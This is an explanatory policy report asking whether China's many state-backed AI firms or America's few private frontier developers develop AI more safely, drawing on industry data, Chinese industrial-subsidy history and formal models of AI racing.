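# Many state-backed AI firms or a few private champions: which develops AI more safely?

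## What is being compared?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. The work takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and researchers who are in short supply. It also creates risks for people outside the company. A model that can find software flaws helps both those who fix them and those who exploit them, and developers cannot yet reliably make very capable models behave as intended. How much care a developer takes depends partly on its competitors, because a company with a rival one month behind it has a reason to cut a month of testing.

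China and the United States build nearly all of these models. China has a many-firm arrangement, in which the state encourages many developers and lets them compete. The United States has a few-champion arrangement, in which a handful of large private developers account for most frontier development. It is not obvious which is safer. Many competitors may push each other to rush, and each additional firm is another place where something can go wrong. A few champions may have the money to test properly, or they may compete even harder because the winner gains so much.

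### China's many firms

Counts of Chinese AI firms vary by source. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, put the number at 5,100 in June 2026. In December, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported more than 6,600, citing the industry ministry. Neither count comes with a definition of an AI firm, so the gap may reflect growth or differences in what was counted.

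Nearly all of these firms are far from the frontier, and at most a few dozen train competitive models of their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, chose six of the most notable for a study of Chinese job advertisements: the specialised model companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and the internet giants Alibaba and ByteDance. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) adds Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan. The newsletter Interconnects has ranked 19 Chinese labs that publish their models.

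New firms keep entering the field, often from other industries. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within a year, by Gul's figures, it accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 and reached the marketplace's top three by the end of the month. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July, six of the ten leading models on OpenRouter came from six different Chinese companies. Programmers there choose partly on price, so the rankings are a better guide to demand than to capability. Firms also drop out. 01.AI was one of the start-ups that Chinese media and investors called the "AI tigers", but since early 2025, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*,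 it has mainly helped businesses use DeepSeek's models.

Lin describes more than thirty provincial governments investing in rival AI companies. Each has its own capital and favoured firms, and some invest in firms based in other provinces. In Anhui's provincial plan, officials justify their AI spending by competition with other regions rather than national security. Government investment of this kind predates the current AI boom. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that officials set up an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and that these funds reached inland areas that had no private investors. AI activity is still concentrated on the coast and in the capital. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80% of the more than 6,000 filings Qian analysed in the national registry of generative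 AI models.

The state encourages and steers all this in several ways. The leadership names the technologies it wants in its five-year plans and in a separate 2017 AI plan. In the plan for 2026–30, it orders Party organs to take "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance. It also urges industries and regions to adopt AI under the AI+ initiative, though Singer and Sheehan consider AI+ closer to a rallying cry than a policy with assigned duties. National and provincial funds buy stakes in AI companies.

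The state also supports developers with computing power and cash. Since 2022 the central government has steered data centres towards western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) counts this project, called East Data, West Computing, among the foundations of the industry. Many local governments hand out vouchers that cover part of a developer's computing bill, and some pay for models directly. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model above a set training size. Model registration is the main control. A company must file any public-facing generative model with regulators before launch. The review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and is mostly about public discourse and social stability.

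### America's few champions

The American list is short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX bought for $250 billion, according to James's *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also train models, but Gul sees Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the contenders for the lead. The United States still produces many models. DIGITIMES counts 50 notable American models in 2025, against 30 Chinese ones.

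Computing power, or compute, shows the concentration best. Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, its middle estimates were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

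These numbers need two qualifications. First, Epoch AI points out that the five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Second, the champions depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, and Anthropic rents most of its capacity from Amazon and from Google, which is one of its closest rivals.

Funding is concentrated in the same places. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, 43% of global venture funding, according to Crunchbase figures in Techmeme's *Global VC funding hit a record $510B in H1 2026*. In the United States, rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of venture dollars over the same months, according to Dina (2026) in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*.

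The American government intervenes mostly through controls on trade and investment. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It also blacklists some foreign firms, screens foreign investment and limits what Americans may invest in Chinese technology. At home it pays for basic research in universities and national laboratories. In mid-2026 it seems to have gone further. *The Kimi K3 Moment* (Bochinski, 2026), an angry blog post by a programmer, blames the administration for holding back Anthropic's Fable model and for putting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through the same process before release. The post is weak evidence for the details, but a government that can delay a flagship model has an active role in its domestic AI industry.

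### How far does the state direct Chinese AI?

American officials have largely concluded that China's progress in AI is the product of deliberate industrial policy, and they built export controls and investment screening on that premise. Their reasoning usually starts from the Chinese leadership's plan, announced in 2017, to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese law also allows the government to compel companies to help.

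Lin, a former CIA analyst, thinks they have mistaken a statement of intentions for an explanation, and that market forces have driven Chinese AI as much as state direction has. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Chinese commentators call this kind of competition, in which everyone spends more effort for shrinking returns, involution (*neijuan*). In 2025 the central government began a campaign against it. Lin takes this as an admission that competition the government had once encouraged was now doing harm. Two years after the first price war, DeepSeek cut its prices by another 75%.

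Qian reaches a similar view from the registry. Private companies have dominated model development and deployment since 2023. State-owned firms have a small presence, with three models from the telecom operator China Mobile and five from its counterpart China Telecom. The leading developers have branched out into video, virtual hosts for online shopping, office tools and medicine, which is hard to reconcile with a single national push towards human-level AI.

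The registry is a good record of who builds models, but it shows little about who pays for them or who can stop them. It lists successive versions of a model as a single entry and omits military and internal systems, and the cash rewards give firms a reason to register models that nobody needs. Qian makes most of these points too, and settles on the word "hybrid".

There is also plenty of evidence that the Chinese government controls companies firmly. After Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators, the government cancelled the $37 billion share sale of his company Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. In April 2026 regulators ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, four months after the deal. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly had to surrender their passports. Yet in 2023 the government softened its draft rules on generative AI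 after companies and scholars objected. Singer and Sheehan find a cycle in which the leadership loosens control when it believes China is behind and tightens it when it feels strong.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the decisions are considered separately. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to enter the business, what to build and what to charge. Governments pay for much of the support around them, from power lines to computing vouchers, and the central government keeps a veto that it uses rarely but to great effect. Yu calls this "managed pluralism", after an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." That description fits the evidence better than either a central plan or a free-for-all. It also makes "state-backed" a safer term for Chinese developers than "state-run".

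### Two variables, four combinations

The debate over planning versus markets is about how much the state directs an industry. The number of competing firms is a separate question, and the two vary independently, as other industries show.

| | Little state direction | Much state direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Many rivals** | Venture-funded start-ups | Chinese solar panels, batteries and electric cars |
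| **Few rivals** | American cloud computing | Chinese telecom networks |

Venture investors funded more than 5,000 start-ups in the second quarter of 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), mostly without a government choosing among them. The Chinese state did much to create competing makers of solar panels and electric cars, and ended up with far more manufacturing capacity than it wanted. A few large private companies rent out most American cloud capacity. China's big telecom operators are also few, but the state owns them.

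Chinese frontier AI belongs in the top row, somewhere between the two columns. American frontier AI belongs at the bottom left, and will move somewhat to the right if Washington keeps holding back releases. Comparing them therefore changes both variables at once. If Chinese developers turned out to test their models less, price wars among many rivals might have left them no money for testing, or regulators might have asked them to focus on political speech instead. These two causes would need quite different remedies.

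Even the number of rivals depends on which risk is being considered. Only the few rivals close enough to overtake a developer matter to its decision whether to rush, but any company with a dangerous model could have it stolen or cause an accident, even if that company has no hope of leading.

### What would count as safer

Racing is one of four outcomes that matter here. It means developing or releasing AI faster than a company would choose to if its rivals had to keep to the same pace. Evidence of racing must show that fear of a competitor changed the company's schedule. Speed alone is not enough, since an efficient laboratory may be fast without skipping any work.

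Duplicated risk arises when several developers separately take the same dangerous step. If ten companies each train a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, thieves have ten places to steal one from, and any of ten safety teams could miss a fault. An arrangement with many companies can therefore carry a high total risk even if each company is careful.

Safety investment is the money, staff, compute and time that developers spend on finding and reducing the dangers of their models. Both the share of a developer's resources and the total amount matter, because a small company may devote a larger share to safety than a large one does and still be unable to afford the most demanding tests.

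Diffusion is how quickly one developer's capability becomes available to others. Researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers. Companies copy a rival's abilities by distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some companies also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Diffusion has large benefits, since it lowers prices and lets outsiders study the models. But it is a safety problem when the capability is dangerous and the original developer can no longer withdraw it.

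An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another, so there may be no overall winner.

### Why two countries cannot settle it

With only two cases, anything else that differs between China and the United States could be the cause of a difference in safety. Access to chips is the most obvious candidate. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chi and Xu's (2026) *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* reports that when MiniMax released its M4 model in December, the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Money is also scarce for the six leading Chinese firms, which earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A Chinese company may therefore train fewer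 giant models because it is prudent or because it is short of chips.

Chinese developers are also behind, though not by much. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best public closed models had reached 93 days earlier. TIME puts the average Chinese lag over a longer period at seven months. Followers face different temptations from leaders because they can copy, and because the most dangerous capabilities will usually have appeared elsewhere first.

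Open weights show how hard it is to separate these causes. Chinese companies publish the weights of far more of their best models than the American leaders do, and Lin attributes this to brutal domestic competition and the shortage of compute. But American companies that trail the leaders publish weights too. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in 2024, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. This suggests being behind accounts for some of the openness, regardless of how many domestic rivals a company has.

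Politics can distort the evidence. Singer and Sheehan expect Chinese companies to hesitate more to depart from the Party's unspoken norms, including on the safety of frontier models, now that the leadership watches them closely. If a Chinese developer says little in public about catastrophic risk, that may reflect caution towards officials more than indifference to the risk.

Market structure is also partly a result of these other differences. In testimony to a House committee, Chan said that Chinese labs have far less compute and capital than their American competitors. This shortage plausibly stops any one Chinese lab from gaining a large lead, so many remain in competition, while the enormous cost of training at American scale limits the number of American labs. The two industries are also not independent cases, because Chinese firms distil American models and developers in each country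 watch what those in the other release.

Better evidence comes from comparisons in which fewer other factors vary. Examples are the same company before and after a rival appears, other Chinese industries under the same government, and models or laboratory games in which a researcher changes only the number of competitors.

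## How do Chinese subsidies produce many rivals and then overcapacity?

Government support can leave an industry with a few large firms or many small ones. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) points out that South Korea promoted heavy industry in the late 1970s and ended up with a few dominant conglomerates, the *chaebol*. In China, support for steel, cars, solar panels and ships produced large numbers of small firms. One likely reason is that much of the Chinese money comes from provincial and city governments, which each want companies of their own.

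Industries that receive this support tend to go through the same cycle. The central government names a priority. Provinces and cities adopt it and offer cheap land and credit, which attracts a wave of new firms. Together these firms build overcapacity, meaning they can produce much more than buyers will take at prices that cover costs. A price war follows, but few firms leave, partly because local governments protect the ones in their own area. Consolidation comes years later.

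### Why local governments back the same industries

Local officials have reasons to copy one another. Their superiors judge them partly on investment and tax revenue, and compare them with officials in nearby cities, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. Backing an industry that Beijing favours also earns them political credit. *Regions urged to rely on local advantages* (Zheng, 2012) reported that nearly all central and western regions had promised major efforts in the central government's seven "strategic emerging industries". Four neighbouring provinces, Henan, Hubei, Anhui and Jiangxi, had all chosen carmaking as a pillar of their economies.

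Fang, Li and Lu (2025) measured this copying nationwide in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*. They used language models to read about 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022, and identified some 770,000 of them as industrial policy. They also used the models to record which industries each document favoured and which tools it offered. They then linked the results to company registrations and tax records.

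Cities tended to favour an industry in the same year as their province did, and followed the central government less closely. The copying was stronger in poorer cities and in provinces with many cities, where more officials compete for the same promotions. It weakened from 2005 and strengthened again after 2013, as power in China became more centralised. Mayors and party secretaries who moved to a new city also tended to favour the same industries there as in their old one.

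Fang and colleagues ranked cities by how early they began to support each industry, and found that late adopters did worse than pioneers. Late adopters also attracted new firms, with no statistically significant difference in number, but those firms had less capital. Companies in these cities gained less revenue and profit from the policy, or even lost some. The late adopters were less likely to pick industries that suited them, and relied more on simple tools such as cash and cheap land than on support for research. Fang and colleagues call all these findings descriptive. Cities choose which industries to support, so late adopters may differ from pioneers in ways that would have hurt their firms anyway.

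The Cato Institute's *Laboratories of Autocracy*, which summarises a study of 115,679 Chinese policies from 2004 to 2020, reports that 82% of the policies in local governments' portfolios began as local initiatives. However, VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy*, by the same researchers, found that the share of top-down policies had risen by about 30% since 2013, and that the average central directive now spread to nearly three times as many prefectures as before. A central signal about AI is therefore likely to produce more local imitation than a similar signal about solar panels did in 2010.

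### Shipbuilding, the best-measured case

Around 2000, Chinese yards built less than 10% of the world's ships. The central government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006–10. Twelve provinces did the same in their own plans, and sixteen in the following round. Jiangsu set up dedicated banks to lend to shipyards. Governments along the coast sold land at heavily reduced prices and issued licences faster.

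Governments rarely publish the size of such subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred it. They collected data from 1998 to 2014 on 266 Chinese shipyards and their Japanese and South Korean competitors, and built a model of the owners' decisions. In the model, an investor opens a yard if the value of the expected profits is at least the cost of entry, and an owner closes a yard if selling it would bring in more than carrying on is worth. Cheap land lowers the cost of entry. Subsidies for production and investment raise the value of both opening a yard and keeping one open, so they bring new firms in and discourage old ones from leaving. They estimated costs before and after the policy began, treated the unexplained drop as subsidy, and simulated the industry with and without the subsidies.

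They estimate the subsidies of 2006–13 at 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), nearly half of the industry's revenue over those years. In the simulations, 143 firms entered and 38 left with the subsidies, compared with 64 and 43 without them. At the height of the boom, more than 30 new yards opened in China each year, compared with one or two in Japan and about the same in South Korea. China's share of the world market rose by over 40%, but 70% of its extra output replaced Japanese and South Korean ships instead of adding to world supply.

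Then the financial crisis of 2008 cut demand, and many yards had no orders. Without the subsidies, the ratio of production to capital, a rough measure of how fully yards use their capacity, would have been 19% higher between 2009 and 2013. Owners kept idle yards open in the hope of a recovery, though they still had to pay for managers, land and maintenance. The industry also became much more fragmented. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms score 1,000 and twenty score 500. China's score fell from 1,200 in 2004 to under 500 in 2013.

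The return on China's shipbuilding subsidies depended on what they paid for. Barwick and colleagues define the return as the extra lifetime profit of Chinese shipbuilders divided by the cost of the subsidy. They simulated each kind of subsidy alone and then all of them together.

| Subsidy | Spending, 2006–13 (billion yuan) | Long-run return |
|---|---|---|
| Entry (cheap land, quick licences) | 431 | 32% |
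| Production (cheap steel, export credit) | 156 | 50% |
| Investment (cheap long-term loans) | 37 | 74% |
| All together | 624 | 18% |

Entry subsidies, which made up more than two-thirds of the money, did worse than any other single type because they attracted small, high-cost shipyards. Combining them with the other subsidies did even worse, because the other subsidies helped keep those shipyards in business.

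The 18% return excludes some benefits. Counting the gains to Chinese shipowners raises it to 24%. The larger fleet also lowered freight rates by about 6% and, by the researchers' rough calculation, raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, though they do not estimate how much better off this made anyone. One weakness of the method is that the subsidy estimate includes any cost advantage the model does not otherwise account for.

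The government eventually reversed course. In 2009 it stopped accepting applications for new shipyards, and from 2014 it gave priority to a "White List" of approved firms. Only 15 yards entered in 2009, and within a couple of years hardly any did. By 2020 the number of active yards had fallen by almost half from its peak. The government found it harder to choose which firms to support than to limit entry. Barwick and colleagues calculated which 56 firms deserved support based on expected profits, and only 31 of them were on the government's list, which favoured state-owned companies.

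The state directed the industry heavily throughout, first increasing the number of firms with entry subsidies and then reducing it with a ban on entry.

### Solar panels

City governments began subsidising solar manufacturers in 2007, before Beijing did. The central government added solar power to its list of strategic industries in 2010, according to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*. Output grew by 76% a year between 2004 and 2013.

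The evidence on solar subsidies in these early years is much more favourable than the evidence on ships. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,718 solar firms in 358 cities from 2004 to 2020, a period when 43 of the cities introduced subsidies. It compared each subsidised city with a combination of cities that never introduced subsidies but had previously followed the same trend. Patenting rose by an average of 64% in the subsidised cities, and revenue, exports and the number of firms also increased. In a model of the whole economy, the subsidies accounted for about half of the fall in solar prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, not counting any gains to the climate.

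That $1.65 is not comparable with the 18% for shipbuilding, because the 18% leaves out most of the gains to buyers. But the industries themselves also differ. In a later summary of their work, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that solar did well because the technology was young. Firms learned by producing, and their knowledge spread to firms in other cities. Barwick and colleagues looked for such learning in shipbuilding, where the technology is decades old, and found none.

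The solar data end in 2020, before the worst of the glut. That year Xi Jinping announced new climate goals, and investment surged. Companies with no background in energy joined in, including a toy manufacturer and a maker of seamless clothing. By 2024, Chinese factories could make more than 1,100 gigawatts (GW) of panels a year, according to *China's solar panel industry is losing money*, from the personal newsletter datacanvas. The whole world installed about 665 GW in 2025, according to the trade association's figures in Caixin's *China's New Solar Build-Out Plunges* (2026).

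Prices of the main solar components fell by between 62% and 83% from 2021 to 2025, according to Caixin's *China's New Solar Power Capacity to Drop for First Time* (2026). At the low point, manufacturers sold panels for 0.6 yuan per watt, when making them cost about 1 yuan per watt. Caixin's *China's Solar Industry Enters Painful Reset* (2026) reports that factories ran at 40–50% of capacity in 2025 and that listed solar companies together lost an estimated 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) or more.

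Even after losses on this scale, the industry had shut less than 10% of its capacity by early 2026. Some local governments have begun to ask for their money back. The authorities in Wuzhou, a city in the south, ordered the toy manufacturer to repay 510 million yuan of incentives and pay a penalty of 51 million. At a trade fair in June 2026, executives told Bloomberg that solar companies were rushing into batteries, and several feared another glut, according to Energy Connects' *China's Crowded Solar Industry Pivots to New Areas of Growth* (2026).

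### Electric cars

Carmakers have been through a milder version. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, counts 130 Chinese makers of electric vehicles. The average selling price at leading firms such as BYD fell from $31,000 in 2021 to $24,000 in 2024. Larger car factories ran at 72.2% of capacity in 2024, just below the 75% that analysts usually treat as the threshold for overcapacity. The figure drops to about 50% if all registered manufacturers are included. That lower figure probably overstates the problem, since some registered companies may barely build cars, but it better shows how slowly failed firms disappear.

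The profit margin of China's car industry fell from 8% in 2017 to 4.1% in 2025. In the first two months of 2026 it was 2.9%, according to Caixin's *Chinese Automakers Report Shrinking Profits for 2025 Amid Brutal Price War* (2026). BYD, the market leader, made 19% less profit in 2025 than in 2024. GAC, a state-owned carmaker, lost 8.8 billion yuan, its first annual loss. Caixin's *Deepening Profit Squeeze Strains Chinese Automakers* (2026) reports that the industry expects five to seven leaders by 2030. If that is right, consolidation will have taken most of a decade from the start of the price war.

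### What the competition achieves

Buyers gain a great deal from this. Solar panels became cheap enough to compete with coal, and Chinese companies now set almost half of the world records for solar cell efficiency, up from none before 2005. BYD cut the price of its Seal saloon from $30,198 to $24,190 between late 2022 and late 2025, while the price of Tesla's comparable Model 3 hardly changed. BYD still had the higher profit margin, according to Rhodium Group's *Why Are Chinese EVs So Cheap?*. So at least some of the low prices come from efficiency rather than selling at a loss.

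Surviving firms are also strong abroad. BYD, for example, exported more than a million vehicles in 2025. Ming Liao, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, expects the same of AI. Liao said in INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution* (2025) that China probably does not need so many language models, but that whoever survives "can be a very strong competitor globally." Failed companies can also leave behind useful resources, such as component suppliers and trained engineers.

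These gains are mostly in things customers notice, such as price and range. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Involution* argues that involution rewards companies for cutting costs and shipping quickly, but that it is less clear whether it suits expensive research with distant, uncertain returns. Much AI safety research is of that kind. Competition can improve safety if buyers can judge it or regulators enforce it, but thin margins leave little money for anything that neither group demands.

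### Does AI repeat the cycle?

AI seems to be in the early stages of this pattern. After the central government published its national AI plan in 2017, more than 20 provinces issued at least 30 AI policies of their own by the end of 2018, according to the British innovation charity Nesta. In 2024 the head of the internet company Baidu called the abundance of AI models a "significant waste of resources". By 2025 Chinese state media were boasting of more than 1,500 models. That year Xi questioned whether every province needed to develop "the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles", as Thorbecke reports in *China's AI Dragons Must Survive 'Involution' to Conquer the World*.

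On 26 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published targets for the use of AI in six sectors of the economy. Two days later an official at the national planning agency promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" in AI. Local officials who want a promotion have much more reason to act on the targets than on the warning, because no city wants to be the only one that stays out.

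After the price war of May 2024, another began in late May 2026, when DeepSeek and Xiaomi cut their prices. According to *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026), Xiaomi made its MiMo V2.5 model 99% cheaper. In June, Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and Alibaba offered its latest Qwen model at half price in a seasonal sale. ByteDance then released a smaller version of its video generator at half the price of the standard one.

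It is harder to tell whether these companies are selling at a loss than it is in solar. The cost of running a model has been falling quickly, so a large price cut may only pass on the savings. Jiang also cites analysts who say Chinese models differ little in capability, which gives customers little reason to pay more for any one of them. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), told Thorbecke that outsiders too often attribute everything to government subsidies. He called the discounts "part of a process" and expected prices to recover as the industry matured. Solar executives had similar hopes, but panel prices are still below the cost of production.

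Data centres are the most likely case of overcapacity in AI. Reuters' *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course*, a 2025 commentary, describes local governments borrowing heavily to hoard chips and build data centres, "many of which are sitting idle." It gives no figures for how many are idle or how much of their capacity is in use, so the claim is much weaker than the evidence on ships or solar panels. It also reports strong demand, with Alibaba's AI revenue more than doubling each year and the chipmaker Cambricon's revenue growing over 40-fold in a year from a low base.

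Data centres can sit idle even while Chinese developers complain of a shortage of computing power. A frontier developer needs large numbers of advanced chips that work together in one place. But a local government that wants to meet an investment target can build a smaller centre with whatever chips it can get, in a place with few customers, and the construction counts towards growth even if nobody uses the centre.

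AI models themselves differ from panels and cars in ways that change the later stages of the cycle:

- **Cost of each extra unit.** Another solar panel needs more silicon, silver and electricity. Another copy of a trained model costs almost nothing, although answering each user's question still takes chips and power. In a price war the price can fall to the cost of answering, which leaves nothing to pay for training. If ten companies each spend $100 million to train similar models, they have spent $1 billion on something that one of them could have supplied to everybody.
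- **Scarce chips.** Local governments could offer solar manufacturers nearly everything they needed to expand. They can offer AI developers land, power and money, but they cannot produce advanced chips. A computing voucher is of little use if nobody has the right computers to rent out. The shortage limits how many companies can train at the frontier, even though open models make it easy to enter the market below it.
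- **Short lives.** An unwanted solar factory can hold down prices for years. AI models go out of date in months. A surplus of old models therefore disappears without anyone having to close them, but companies must keep paying for new ones to stay in the market.

AI is therefore unlikely to end up with a solar-style glut of models. The waste comes instead from repeated training, which duplicates the risk as well as the expense. Data centres are closer to the old pattern because they are physical, local and easy to count as investment. Humanoid robots are also closer to it. Gradient Flow cites a count of more than 140 Chinese manufacturers with over 330 products, while companies are still working out many of the commercial uses.

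A price war is also different from a race to build the most capable model. A company can compete on price by making an existing model cheaper to run, which adds little danger in itself. How far Chinese developers are also racing on capability is a separate question. The price war affects it mainly through funding, because a company that earns almost nothing per customer needs investors or its other businesses to pay for its next training run.

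### The anti-involution campaign

Beijing's campaign against involution, which began in 2025, had some early success in solar. Regulators moved against below-cost sales in the middle of that year, and prices stabilised, according to Jiemian's *China's solar industry enters a deeper adjustment*. The price of polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells, rose to between 50,000 and 60,000 yuan a ton by July.

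The gains did not last. In June 2026 the most expensive polysilicon sold for 34,700 yuan. Manufacturers made 35% fewer panels in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but Caixin reported that four leading companies still expected to lose billions of yuan between them. OPIS's *Fragmented Strategies Complicate China's Solar Market Rebalancing* (2026) reports two explanations from people in the industry: regulators had intervened too weakly, and manufacturers preferred to look for their own ways to survive than to cut output together.

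When manufacturers tried to act together, another part of the government stopped them. In December 2025, nine polysilicon makers and the trade association set up a joint company to buy up surplus capacity from weaker producers. It had 3 billion yuan of capital, but the purchases would probably have cost tens of billions. In January 2026 the antitrust regulator warned that the plan risked creating a monopoly and told the firms to stop coordinating output and prices. The state wanted less capacity, but the quickest way to cut it was to let producers form a cartel. In April the government took a simpler step and ended the 9% export tax rebate on solar products. S&P Global China Ratings (2026) expected this to drive out inefficient producers sooner by raising their export costs.

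In the car industry the results are mixed. City News Service's *China Car Market Shifts from Price Wars to Rivalry in New Models* (2026) reports that carmakers had cut the prices of 77 models in 2026, only four fewer than the year before, although most of these now ran on petrol. It nevertheless concludes that direct price cutting has ended. Much of the competition has moved to new models. *'Do or die' for small carmakers* (Ren, 2026) reports that a record 156 were due in the second half of 2026, and that small firms feared another price war. Some competition has also moved abroad. *Beijing warns automakers against overseas price wars* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 1 September regulators warned carmakers against starting price wars in foreign markets.

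Later that month the government tried to make its ban on selling below cost easier to enforce. Existing law gave little detail on how to calculate the cost. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) describes a notice of 10 September from the planning agency and the market regulator. Under the notice, officials should in principle use the company's own cost of making the specific product. If they cannot calculate that, they should use the industry average and allow prices somewhat below that average. Ten days later the market regulator promised cost investigations and price inspections, and said it would speed up a revision of the Price Law, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026).

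The pricing rule could speed up consolidation or delay it, depending on how often officials fall back on the industry's average cost instead of using each firm's own. If each firm must cover its own cost, an inefficient firm cannot legally match an efficient rival's price and may have to leave the market. A price floor near the industry average helps inefficient firms survive, because it stops the most efficient firms from charging as little as they otherwise could.

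It is too early to measure the effect of the notice. An official at the planning agency said in September that the campaign was working but that irrational competition remained prominent in some industries. Factory-gate prices rose by 0.4% in August after falling by 0.7% in July, but the statistics bureau attributed the rise partly to demand from industrial upgrading. Gradient Flow suggests that the campaign does not address the underlying causes, since local governments still need growth and subsidies still favour strategic industries. During an earlier wave in shipbuilding, a ban on new entrants reduced their number much faster than losses had. Fang and colleagues found that, across all industries, restrictive policies took about two years to reduce the number of new firms.

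These rules would be hard to apply to AI. The September notice covers industrial products. To use its method on a model, officials would have to decide how much of the training cost to assign to each answer, and over how many months to spread it. If they counted only the chips and electricity that an answer uses, even a 99% price cut might be legal. If they included training, the cost per answer would depend on how many customers the company eventually attracts, and companies cut prices to attract customers.

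## Do the formal models say that more rivals mean less safety?

Subsidies like China's bring more firms into an industry, and economists have built several models of how the number of firms affects how careful they are. These models can isolate the effect of adding a rival, though they don't prove that real developers behave the same way. In most of them, a developer takes more risks once it has a rival. Their results differ on what happens as the number of competing developers rises above two, mostly because of a few assumptions.

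### Skill and caution in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that several later papers build on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

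A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams therefore mean less safety, because the gain from cutting safety stays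 the same while each team expects to win less often and so gives less weight to the danger of its own project.

The result depends on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with e = 0.5. At μ = 1, going from the least skill to the most helps a team only as much as going from full caution to none, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by taking risks. At μ = 5, skill matters five times as much.

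| Probability of disaster | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When risk-taking can replace skill, going from two teams to five raises the danger in every row of the table. When skill matters most, the extra teams can lower the danger, but only if each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over the runner-up allows, and leads shrink as the number of teams grows.

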